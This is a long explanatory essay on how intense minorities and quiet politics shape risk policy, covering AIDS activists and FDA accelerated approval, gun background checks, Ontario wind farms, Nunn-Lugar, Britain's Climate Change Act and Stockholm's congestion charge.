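The FDA could move quickly when the evidence was dramatic. In September 1986 researchers stopped a 282-patient trial of AZT, the first drug to show an effect on AIDS. Sixteen people taking a placebo had died, compared with one taking AZT, the FDA official Robert Temple said in an interview in *Fast Track* (Messner, 2008). About 4,000 patients received the drug outside the trial over the next six months. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987 based on this one study, although nobody knew how the drug would affect people at an earlier stage of infection.

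The protest group ACT UP (the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power) was founded in New York that month, so it can't have caused the approval. It also didn't originate the rule, also proposed that March, that gave seriously ill patients a formal route to experimental drugs outside trials. Messner traces the idea to informal FDA practice and reform proposals from before the epidemic. She also shows how much the Reagan administration, which wanted less regulation of every kind, contributed to it. The White House budget office wanted the FDA to grant patients' requests for a drug unless the agency could show that the drug was unfit for use. The FDA commissioner, Frank Young, argued against this for at least a year before the administration overruled him.

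On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Ten days later the agency published a rule letting it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second of the usual three phases of human trials, without waiting for the large final phase. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits ACT UP's confrontations with speeding up approval by two years or more. Vice President George H. W. Bush had asked for the rule, however, and the FDA modelled it on its handling of AZT. Drug companies had also long wanted similar changes. The activists gave the demand for speed a moral force it had lacked when it came from companies and economists, and Epstein thinks the demonstrations helped make officials listen to the activists.

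### A seat on the committees

Most treatment activists wanted to negotiate, so they had to learn the science. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist, told Epstein that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington became an important contributor to their work.

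ACT UP set out its programme in 1989 in *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, which demanded that people with AIDS and their advocates help design trials and have full votes on the committees that chose which drugs to test and on the FDA's advisory panels.

The activists also had a good argument that strict trial rules could spoil the data they were meant to protect. To get clean results, researchers excluded patients who had taken certain other drugs. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug that might stop him going blind, but he was ineligible because he had already tried another treatment for the same infection. Patients lied about their past treatment to get into a trial, or secretly took other medicines during it. Some statisticians and doctors already favoured trials that resembled ordinary medical practice, and researchers needed patients who would enrol and follow instructions.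 Trials began to admit a wider range of people and let them take other medicines.

By the early 1990s activists sat on FDA advisory panels and were voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug trials. ACT UP could send people who knew what patients would accept, whereas the yellow vests in France had refused to recognise any representatives. It is less certain whom the ACT UP activists represented. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and one activist told Epstein that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists.

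### Approval on the basis of a blood count

More than 35,000 people had taken the drug ddI outside trials by 1991, according to *TAG at 20*, Harrington's history of the group he later helped to lead. The FDA approved ddI that year because it slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The trial had not yet shown whether patients taking it lived longer or stayed healthier.

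In December 1992 the FDA turned this approach into a general rule called *accelerated approval*. The rule relies on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure such as a blood count or tumour size that stands in for a direct benefit to the patient. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* gives the FDA's two standards. For ordinary approval, the measure must be known to predict a real benefit, such as longer life, while for accelerated approval it need only be "reasonably likely" to do so. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

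Surrogates save time because deaths accumulate slowly. Suppose 5 per cent of patients with a disease die each year and a drug would reduce that to 4 per cent. In a one-year trial with 200 people in each group, researchers would expect ten deaths without the drug and eight with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A blood test would give them 400 measurements within weeks. But a drug can improve the blood count without slowing the disease, or can do harm that does not show up in the count.

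### Activists who asked for more evidence

This soon happened with AZT. The Concorde trial, run in Britain, Ireland and France, gave 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms either AZT immediately or a placebo, followed by AZT if they became ill. The group given AZT immediately had higher CD4 counts throughout. Yet after three years 92 per cent of them were alive, compared with 94 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The early results, released in spring 1993, meant that thousands of people without symptoms had been taking a toxic drug with no lasting benefit.

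Harrington's own vote on ddC, another drug of the same type, gave him reason to reconsider. As a member of the FDA panel in April 1992, he voted to approve it because patients badly needed new treatments, not because it looked effective. He now judges that it had no benefit. Patients had won faster access to drugs that did little for them, and neither they nor their doctors could tell which were worth taking.

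By 1994 he and others had left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). That summer the drug company Roche sought accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new and more promising class of drugs, protease inhibitors. Fewer than 1,000 people had taken it, for less than a year, and the dose later proved far too low. TAG urged FDA commissioner David Kessler to require a trial large and long enough to show whether such drugs helped patients. Other activists were furious, and TAG briefly became the most unpopular organisation in the movement. Its opponents had a serious case, because more than 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995 and many of them could not wait for a better trial.

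The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval at the end of 1995, but TAG influenced how companies tested later drugs. TAG's Spencer Cox first proposed the design Abbott used in its trial of ritonavir, a stronger protease inhibitor, in which patients could keep taking their existing drugs while half of them added ritonavir. Three-drug combinations came into wide use in 1996, and deaths fell steeply. Faster approval got the new drugs to patients sooner, but it could not help until researchers had found drugs that worked. A former activist makes this point in The Nation (2023), recalling that the movement fought as hard to improve research as it did for accelerated approval.

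### The record since 1992

Accelerated approval came to be used well beyond the AIDS emergency that led to it. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counts 278 approvals. In the first ten years, 65 per cent were for infectious diseases, mainly HIV, but in the last ten, 83 per cent were for cancer. Of the 111 granted before 2012, 88 had become ordinary approvals, 18 had been withdrawn, and five still awaited a confirmatory trial or its review. Only 51 of the 167 granted from 2012 onwards had become ordinary approvals, partly because confirmatory trials take years.

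A drug can convert from accelerated to ordinary approval without evidence that it lengthens survival. In 2019, Bishal Gyawali and colleagues examined 93 accelerated approvals for cancer and found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of them. In many other cases, the confirmatory trial had also measured a surrogate. The use of surrogates has also spread to drugs that never went through accelerated approval. *Informed decision‐making* cites a review of 194 cancer approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019, more than half of which were ordinary approvals.

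Companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could end a drug's sales. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, simplified withdrawal, and made companies report on the trial's progress every six months.

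Late studies are also a problem outside this programme. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that the company run a further safety study. By autumn 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients, and the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

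The FDA does refuse and withdraw approvals. In April 2021 its advisers voted against keeping accelerated approvals for certain uses of the cancer drugs Keytruda and Opdivo (The Pharma Letter, *Mood music changes as FDA gets tough on early I-O nods*, 2021). On 30 September 2026 the agency withdrew its 2020 approval of Zepzelca for previously treated small cell lung cancer because the confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026). That same month Merck and Daiichi Sankyo gave up plans to seek accelerated approval for another lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it (Fidler, *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*, 2026).

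### Who holds the power now

Scholars disagree about how much authority the FDA gave up. According to a legal history summarised by PYMNTS, the AIDS movement permanently moved some decisions from the agency to patients and their doctors. Carpenter thinks the FDA adapted to a threat to its moral standing while preserving its principles and power. The first account fits the use of experimental drugs outside trials, where patients did gain a choice. Carpenter's account fits the sale of drugs better, since companies still need the FDA's permission and the FDA still decides what counts as evidence.

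The activists' later conduct also supports Carpenter's argument. They had taken ineffective drugs, and by 1994 some of them were asking the agency to be stricter. The agency would not have had these allies if it had kept the activists out, and it would have had less evidence to offer them if it had approved whatever they asked for.

Patient groups that followed the AIDS activists' example have not always shared their aims. Asterisk's reviewer notes that many became professional organisations with funding from drug companies. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug centre, Janet Woodcock, overruled her own staff to approve Exondys, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it worked. The reviewer, who worked at the FDA for years, still regards patients' influence as a useful check on the agency's tendency to be too cautious.

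## Small determined groups against large mild majorities: gun checks and wind farms

People with AIDS were a small group with an urgent need, and they helped to change how the US government approved drugs. Small determined groups can also block policies that most people favour. For years, about nine in ten Americans have told pollsters that they want every gun buyer to pass a background check, yet Congress has never required it. In Ontario, Canada, 90 per cent of people polled in 2010 said they supported wind energy in their region, but the government froze new projects two years later. The usual explanation, that opponents cared more than supporters did, fits the wind farms well but the gun checks only in part.

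### Seventy voters against ten

Suppose a senator represents 100 voters. Seventy mildly favour a new safety rule, twenty have no view, and ten dislike it so much that they would change their vote to stop it. The senator expects to win the next election by 54 votes to 46, and her challenger opposes the rule. Six of the ten strong opponents normally vote for her.

| Senator's position | Votes she loses | Votes she gains | Result |
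|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the rule | 0 | 0 | Wins 54–46 |
| Supports it, and none of the 70 switch to her | 6 | 0 | Loses 48–52 |
| Supports it, and three of the 70 switch to her | 6 | 3 | Wins 51–49 |

Siding with the 70 costs her the seat if the votes she loses exceed the votes she gains by more than half of her expected lead:

lost − gained > (54 − 46) ÷ 2 = 4

If she opposes the rule, the 70 are a little disappointed but still vote on taxes, health care or party loyalty. But she would need only three of them to switch to her to save her seat. A senator who expected to win by 60 to 40 could support the rule, gain no votes and still win by 54 to 46, so a small group has the most power in a close election.

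The political scientist Robert Dahl asked in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) whether a majority that barely cares should prevail over a minority that cares a great deal. Counting each vote once gives no extra weight to strong feelings, and Dahl doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably identify the minorities that have them. Elections still give such minorities some weight because, as *Guns and votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2013) points out, people have only one vote with which to judge a politician on many issues.

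Mancur Olson and James Q. Wilson explained why the minority is also likely to be better organised. If a rule costs ten firms £1 million each and saves ten million people £2 each, it does twice as much good as harm, but only the firms have reason to hire a lobbyist. Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group tend to leave the work to one another. Wilson (1980) added that a policy with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits usually needs a politician or campaigner to take up the public's cause.

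### The Senate vote of 2013

Since 1994 licensed American gun dealers have had to check whether a buyer has a criminal record or is disqualified for another reason. Federal law does not require this of private sellers, so a person who would fail the check can try to buy from a stranger at a gun show or online. Stanford Public Pulse, a review of opinion polls, puts support for checking all buyers at roughly nine in ten. Even in Arizona, a state with a strong gun culture, OH Predictive Insights' *81% of Arizona Voters Support Universal Background Checks for Gun Purchases* (2026) found that only 16 per cent of voters opposed such checks.

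In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for a proposal to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online, but it failed because Senate rules required 60 votes. Four Democrats from Republican-leaning states opposed it, and three of their seats were up for election in 2014. A fifth Democrat, the majority leader, voted no only so that he could bring the proposal back.

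*Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2014) tested whether senators respond to elections in this way. Senators serve six years, and a third of them face election every two years, so the researchers could compare those close to an election with those further away, and follow the same senator through a term. Democrats voted against gun control more often as their election approached, but only in states with a mid-sized group of pro-gun voters. Republicans did not change position. That fits the example of the 100 voters, since a very small group cannot decide an election and a very large one gives a senator reason to oppose gun control throughout the term. A later paper, *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018), found that Republican senators voted for more environmental protection before elections, so an intense minority can also push for regulation.

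But pressure on Democrats cannot by itself explain the 2013 defeat. If all five had voted yes, the proposal would still have been one vote short, because only four of the 45 Republicans supported it. The Fulcrum suggests that Republicans opposed it simply because members of Congress answer mainly to the people who elected them. Only 24 per cent of those who voted for a Republican House member in 2020 wanted to make it harder to buy a gun. Many Republicans tell pollsters they favour background checks, but their representatives could reasonably conclude that these voters did not want stricter gun laws in general.

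### How committed gun owners are

Opponents of gun control have a reputation as single-issue voters. In October 2015 Gallup asked registered voters whether they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on gun control. *Quarter of U.S. Voters Say Candidate Must Share View on Guns* reports a clear difference between those who wanted looser laws and those who wanted stricter ones. Later surveys, by Gallup (2017) and in PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted*, found a smaller gap between gun owners and other voters and almost none between the parties.

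| Survey | Would vote only for a candidate who shares their views on guns |
|---|---|
| Gallup, 2015 | 40% of those who wanted looser laws, 21% of those who wanted stricter laws |
| Gallup, 2017 | 30% of gun owners, 20% of non-owners |
| Gallup, 2017 | 23% of Republicans, 25% of Democrats |
| PRRI, 2023 | 41% of Republicans, 40% of Democrats |

These percentages also don't measure the size of each group. Several times as many Americans wanted stricter laws as looser ones in 2015, so single-issue voters on the stricter side probably outnumbered those on the looser side. People who wanted to keep the law as it was could also punish a senator for changing it, which narrows the difference. The surveys therefore only weakly support the example of the 70 and the ten.

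Evidence about political activity is somewhat stronger. Oliphant and Gramlich of the Pew Research Center report that 21 per cent of gun owners had at some time contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12 per cent of non-owners, and that 28 per cent of owners had donated to organisations that take a position on guns, compared with 10 per cent of non-owners. About three in ten adults owned a gun when Pew asked in 2017, so owners made up more than half of the donors but less than half of those who contacted officials. Not all of these owners were objecting to new laws, but owners who wanted looser laws were twice as likely to have contacted an official in the past year as owners who wanted stricter ones.

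Organisation accounts for much of the difference. Pacific Standard's *These Charts Help Explain NRA Politics* gives Pew's figures for gun owners who belong to the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby. About 46 per cent of them had contacted an official, compared with 15 per cent of other gun owners, who were barely more active than people without guns. The association attracts people who already care about gun rights, but it also tells them when a vote is coming and whom to call.

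### When voters decided directly

The majority for background checks may be smaller than polls suggest, as Nate Cohn argued in the *New York Times* in 2022, using ballot measures from four Democratic-leaning states. Washington voted in 2014 on checks for most private sales, Nevada and Maine voted on similar measures in 2016, and California voted that year on checks for ammunition buyers. National surveys implied overwhelming support, but the yes vote ranged from 48 to 63 per cent. Maine's measure failed by 52 to 48, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?*

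Mellman (2022), in *Polls vs. initiative results*, replied that ballot measures are a poor guide to opinion. Mellman, a Democratic pollster, had worked for the Nevada campaign, which gave him an interest in the argument but also unusually direct evidence. Nevada's ballot asked voters to amend a chapter of the state's statutes "except in certain circumstances", and when his firm tested several legal wordings of one measure, support varied by 25 points. Opponents told voters that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would be a crime, although the measure exempted this. More than half of the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both, and the campaign encouraged them to treat the vote as a matter of identity.

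Mellman's account explains why the polls and the results differed, but a senator still cannot rely on the 90 per cent majority. If she supports background checks, she will face the same advertisements and appeals to identity at the next election. She can count only on the support that remains after such a campaign, which was between a half and two thirds in states that lean Democratic and is probably lower elsewhere. Many of the 70 mild supporters in the example might therefore drop their support once opponents start to campaign.

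### The federal law of 2022

In May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later Congress passed its first significant gun law in nearly thirty years. The Rockefeller Institute's *Understanding the New Gun Policy Collision* gives the votes as 65 to 33 in the Senate and 234 to 193 in the House. Fifteen Republican senators joined all 50 Democrats.

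Guns had become a more pressing issue. Marist Poll's *Gun Violence in the U.S., June 2022* (2022) found that 72 per cent of Americans, and 65 per cent of Republicans, said the shootings had made them more likely to vote that November. People often overstate such intentions, but Republican senators also had evidence that their own voters supported the bill. The political scientists McDermott and Jones (2022) think this evidence helped to win over the fifteen. Only two of them faced re-election that year and four were retiring, so most had time for any anger among voters to fade.

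Negotiators had also dropped the most contested demand, checks on all private sales, which gun-rights groups had fought since Sandy Hook. The law added checks on the juvenile and mental-health records of buyers under 21, clarified which sellers need a dealer's licence and funded state programmes. McDermott and Jones call it "a far cry" from what large majorities wanted, but Republicans could support it without accepting checks on all private sales.

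### Wind turbines in Ontario

A background check usually means a short wait for an honest buyer, so the dispute over guns is more about values and identity than about burdens concentrated on a few people. Wind farms fit Olson and Wilson's theory better, because a few communities live with the turbines while everyone benefits from cleaner electricity.

Ontario's Liberal government came to power in 2003 promising to stop burning coal, which then supplied about a fifth of the province's electricity. It offered developers a guaranteed price for wind power, and in 2009 its Green Energy Act took away municipalities' power to refuse projects. Premier Dalton McGuinty later said that leaving decisions to local authorities would have kept the industry out of Ontario. By the election of October 2011, more than 50 groups were campaigning against wind farms, 78 municipalities had passed non-binding resolutions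 against them, and both main opposition parties had promised to end the guaranteed price.

Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, measured how the turbines affected the Liberal vote. Developers chose the windiest sites and local people could not stop them, so local politics did not determine which places got turbines. The study covered the 26 electoral districts with at least one proposed wind farm, divided into 6,186 precincts of about 350 voters each. By 2011, 184 precincts had a proposed or working turbine, including 52 with a working one. Stokes compared the change in the Liberal vote between 2003 and 2011 in these precincts with the change in the others.

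The Liberals lost about 4 to 5 percentage points more where developers had proposed or built a turbine, and 8 to 10 points more where one was already working. These losses disappeared beyond about 3 km from the turbines. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, since wind should affect votes only through the turbines it attracts. This method gave a loss of about 8 points within 3 km of a proposal. The federal Liberal Party, which had no part in the policy, lost only 1 or 2 points in the same areas, so most of these voters blamed the government responsible for it.

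People had evidently not got used to the turbines by election day, although some turbines had been running only a short time. Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes because of the turbines, or roughly one in every 700 cast in the province. The party fell one seat short of a majority. Stokes thinks the turbines may not have changed the result in any single district, although newspapers blamed wind farms for the loss of rural seats. Her method compares precincts near turbines with others in the same districts, so it would miss a wider rural reaction and votes that the policy won in the cities.

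The government froze the wind programme in 2012, and Stokes thinks local opposition was the likely reason. She calls this a possible failure of democratic accountability, since a few communities gave politicians reason to abandon a policy that most people supported. Dahl's question makes that judgement less obvious, because a resident who hears a turbine every night has more at stake than a supporter in Toronto who would hardly notice its absence. But strong opposition is an unreliable sign of harm, because opponents of local projects tend to be wealthier, better educated and more likely to vote. A government that yields to them may just move the turbines to a poorer place with fewer campaigners.

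Ontario still closed its last coal plant in 2014, so the opponents stopped wind farms without stopping the phase-out of coal. In 2018 a new Conservative government cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts and promised to save electricity customers C$790 million, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario Government to Cancel and Wind Down 758 Renewable Energy Contracts* (2018). By then the complaints had spread from people living near wind farms to electricity customers more widely.

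Municipalities have since regained a say, and developers now need their support. In its *LT2 RFP Contract Award Municipal Guide* (2026), the provincial grid operator IESO announced contracts in June 2026 for 12 solar projects and one wind project, the first large renewable plants to be built in Ontario in a decade. The campaign group Wind Concerns Ontario counts 159 municipalities, more than a third of the province's total, that have declared themselves unwilling hosts for wind farms in its *LT2 RFP April 21, 2026, Feedback Form* (2026).

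### Giving a mild majority more weight

A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue alone, so a mild supporter's vote counts as much as a determined opponent's. In the example of the 100 voters, the rule would pass easily if the 70 kept supporting it. Washington's legislature let a bill on background checks die in 2013, and campaigners took the proposal to the ballot the next year and won by a wide margin, according to MPR News' *Gun control groups aim their money at states* (2016). But many states do not allow such measures, and there are no national ones. Officials may also not enforce a measure that passes. Nevada voters narrowly passed a background-check measure in 2016, but the FBI declined to run the checks and the state did not enforce it. Private buyers there faced no new checks until a replacement law took effect in 2020.

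Supporters can also organise. Fortune (2016) reported that by 2016 gun-control groups, including one founded by the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, were outspending their opponents in all four states with gun measures on the ballot. Opponents can buy influence in the same way, as AI companies have tried to do in their campaign against safety laws.

A government can create local supporters for wind farms by sharing the income. UConn Today's *More Wind Energy Infrastructure = More Votes for Incumbents* describes a study of Minnesota elections from 2008 to 2018, in which the governing party's vote rose by an average of 1.8 to 9 points in precincts that gained turbines. This may be partly because Minnesota taxes wind power and gives the revenue to counties and townships. Leipziger Zeitung's *When wind turbines become visible why does public support often wane* (2026) reports German research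 on more than 28,000 turbines. In communities that could see a neighbour's turbines but received none of the tax revenue, parties that favoured renewable energy lost votes in recent years, though not in the early years of the energy transition. The losses were larger where opponents had organised, and there was some evidence that local economic benefits and a chance to invest reduced them.

Shocking events can make mild supporters care more, but usually not for long. The Senate voted in 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook shooting, and in 2022, 30 days after the Uvalde shooting. The faster vote in 2022 gave opponents less time to organise and voters less time to turn to other things, but the bill was also much weaker, so speed alone did not decide the outcome.

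## Risk policies that lasted without public demand

Mass shootings pushed the US Congress to act on guns, but governments adopt most risk policies without such pressure from voters, and some of those policies have lasted. In 1991 Congress began paying to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, although most Americans opposed giving the Soviet Union money. In 2008 Britain's parliament voted almost unanimously for a law requiring governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions for decades. Even when voters ignore a policy, organised groups that follow the issue can still block it.

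### Who wins when voters are not watching

Pepper Culpepper, the political scientist who analysed Monti's government in Italy, uses the term *quiet politics* for policymaking on issues that get little public attention. He developed the idea in a 2011 book about corporate control in Europe and Japan. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) summarises the book's finding that the more the public cares about an issue, the less managers' organisations can disproportionately influence its rules.

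A ministry writing a safety rule for pressure valves in chemical plants needs to know how often the valves fail and what better ones would cost. Chemical companies have that information, so officials invite company engineers onto the advisory committee, and a reporter covering the rule will probably call the same engineers for a quote. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, identifies these two advantages as a strong capacity to lobby and the deference of legislators and journalists to managers' expertise. Because no minister will lose an election over valves, the side with better information and access usually wins.

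Business does not always win when an issue gets little public attention, and other groups can use the same quiet methods. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) cites research on powerful Danish unions that also prefer to make deals out of public view. Companies lose much of their advantage when they disagree with each other. After David Cameron's government made clear it would restructure Britain's large banks, for example, each bank fought for its own interests. Publicity does not reliably help the weaker side. Swiss businesses lost a popular vote on executive pay but defeated an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms.

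Working quietly to reduce a risk may avoid a public backlash, but it leaves a policy's supporters without voters to call on if the policy threatens an industry. They will then face their best-organised opponents in committee rooms, where those opponents are strongest. Legislatures have passed some AI bills with little public notice, but this doesn't protect a bill from companies that are following it.

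### Help for a former enemy

After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its weapons. It had 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

Americans were reluctant to pay for aid to the Soviets. The Los Angeles Times' *75% in Poll Oppose Giving Soviets Cash* reports a survey shortly after the coup in which three quarters opposed cash grants and only 40 per cent supported low-interest loans, though many favoured humanitarian and technical assistance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Caution Still Much in Evidence* similarly found that the public wanted to help in principle but was unwilling to go much further.

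That autumn two Democrats, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, added $1 billion in Soviet aid to a $291 billion defence bill, but they soon had to remove it. The Los Angeles Times article *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* describes opposition from both parties during hard economic times. Harris Wofford had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing needs at home, and Democratic leaders were accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting those needs. The administration said only that it had "no objection" to the plan. Nunn told the Senate that colleagues agreed with him in private but that their constituents wanted Congress to take care of Americans first.

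Within weeks Nunn returned with a different proposal and a Republican partner, Richard Lugar.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats | A Democrat and a Republican |
| Money | $1 billion | Up to $500 million, later cut to $400 million |
| Purpose | Humanitarian aid and help with dismantling weapons | Securing and destroying weapons |
| Result | Sponsors withdrew it | Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8 |

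Senators had also heard new evidence. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) describes how Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed Nunn and Lugar, and then a larger group of senators, on a study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for the study. Several senators who had opposed the first plan changed their minds. Soviet officials and scientists also came to Washington to ask for help, which made the danger harder to dismiss.

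The sponsors, the sum and the purpose all changed after the failed first attempt, so it is a poor control for showing what the research achieved, although some accounts treat it as one. Soskis more cautiously concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast.

Senators were careful about how the vote would look at home. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Robert Byrd of West Virginia assured his constituents that the spending was not foreign aid in the usual sense, and that he had voted against most foreign aid for years. He called it a way to protect the United States and eventually spend less on defence. The Republican leader, Bob Dole, and the Democrat Al Gore both said that nobody should attack Bush for spending the money. The amendment allowed the president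 to spend it but did not require him to. Public opinion thus influenced the programme's design but did not stop it.

### What the programme destroyed, and how it ended

The first $400 million, about $1.60 per American, came from the existing defence budget. DTRA credits the programme with destroying 2,531 missiles over more than 25 years, thereby deactivating up to 7,616 warheads. These included every missile and warhead in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The programme also improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites and provided civilian work for more than 22,000 weapons scientists. Nobody can know how many weapons would otherwise have gone missing.

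The programme's supporters changed their argument for it as the danger changed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* traces the shift from an emergency response to the Soviet collapse, to a longer effort against smuggling, and then to keeping weapons from terrorists. Congress questioned particular projects and adjusted their budgets, and critics, including the libertarian Cato Institute in *Nunn-Lugar Act*, called the programme wasteful and dangerous. Even so, American spending on this and related programmes had reached about $1.65 billion a year by 2013.

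The two governments, not American voters, wound down the work in Russia. The agreement governing it expired in June 2013, and they signed a narrower one. Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that Russia no longer needed the money, feared revealing secrets and resented depending on Washington. It also objected to rules that shielded American contractors from almost all liability for accidents. In December 2014, after the conflict over Ukraine had damaged relations, Russia ended most of the remaining work. The Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that Congress voted that month to withhold $92.3 million for nuclear security work in Russia. By then the American programme had spread to more than 30 other countries.

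### Britain's climate law

The UK's Climate Change Act had more public backing than Nunn-Lugar. Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth drafted a bill in 2005, and their "Big Ask" campaign won the support of more than 100 organisations and 412 MPs. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), the Labour government resisted until the new Conservative leader, David Cameron, adopted the idea to improve his party's image. Labour did not want to be the only major party against it. In October 2008, MPs voted for the law by 465 to five.

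However, the campaigners had built demand for a target, not for any charge or ban needed to meet it. The act originally required emissions to fall 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, and a Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019. Ministers must also set *carbon budgets*, which limit total emissions over five years. For example, a budget of 1,000 million tonnes would allow 220 million in a cold year if emissions averaged 195 million in the other four. Ministers must set each budget 12 years in advance.

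An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each carbon budget and reports on progress every year. The government must respond but need not agree. Cameron had wanted experts to set the targets, but Labour kept that power with ministers, who also choose the measures. Judges can enforce the government's duty to have a credible plan. The High Court ruled the government's plan unlawful in 2022 for lack of detail, and ruled against its replacement in 2024.

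This arrangement made agreement easy at first, because a party could vote for a distant target without telling anyone to buy a heat pump. Much of the early progress came from closing coal power stations, which required little of households. Later cuts depend more on changes in how people heat their homes and travel. A parliamentary committee warned in a 2026 report that the government cannot assume public consent if costs arrive early and unevenly while benefits come later or are hard to see, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

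### The end of the party consensus

In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if they returned to power. The party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the law forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills, make people poorer and drive industry out of Britain. Theresa May, who raised the target to net zero as Conservative prime minister, said the pledge "upends 17 years of consensus", according to E3G's *Pledge to axe UK Climate Change Act backfires*.

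Carbon Brief disputes much of the Conservatives' case. The act does not require any particular policy, and Jim Watson, an energy specialist quoted by Carbon Brief, blames high gas prices for most of the rise in bills. The Climate Change Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at £116 billion over 25 years, or about £70 per person per year. But that average subtracts later savings from earlier spending, and a family that has to replace its boiler this winter could face a bill of thousands of pounds.

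Rising bills gave opponents a chance to attack the act, but party competition probably mattered too. In 2006 Cameron hoped to win voters by supporting climate action, and the rivalry between parties then made it embarrassing to oppose the act. By October 2025 Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that had promised to "ditch net-zero", led the polls, so the Conservatives had reason to fear losing voters if they kept supporting the act.

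The act has so far outlasted the consensus. In June 2026 the government proposed a budget for 2038 to 2042 that would cut emissions by about 87 per cent, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*. Holder's *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target* reports that MPs approved it comfortably that month despite Conservative and Reform opposition. At the end of the summer the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose abolishing the act and the committee, but the plan had been called off by the night before. The Liberal Democrat MP Heylings, who attacks the proposal in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, concedes that the reason may have been procedural, since Bowie had just become his party's energy spokesman and only backbenchers can use that kind of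 bill. The act will face a harder test at the next general election, due by August 2029.

### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm's congestion charge drew public attention from the start. From 3 January 2006, drivers paid up to about €2 each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday, with a daily limit of about €6. The Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. The small Green Party forced a trial anyway, by making it a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government, according to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* by the transport economist Jonas Eliasson, who helped to design the scheme. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that support for the trial fell significantly between 2004 and 2005, as the start approached.

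Opinion changed after the charge took effect. The questions in the table differ, so the figures show the direction of the change better than its exact size.

| Date | Measure | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the trial | Would probably or most likely vote for a permanent charge | 34% |
| Last poll during the trial | Support for the trial | 54% |
| September 2006 | Referendum in the city | 53% |
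| 2007 | Support for the charge | 66% |

The first and third figures come from TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, and the 2007 poll comes from Corporate Knights, a Canadian magazine. Support later exceeded two thirds.

Some people who paid the charge could not vote in the city's referendum. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and a majority of all the votes combined opposed the charge. The centre-right parties that had campaigned against it won the national election on the same day, but they brought the charge back permanently in August 2007 and directed the revenue to new roads.

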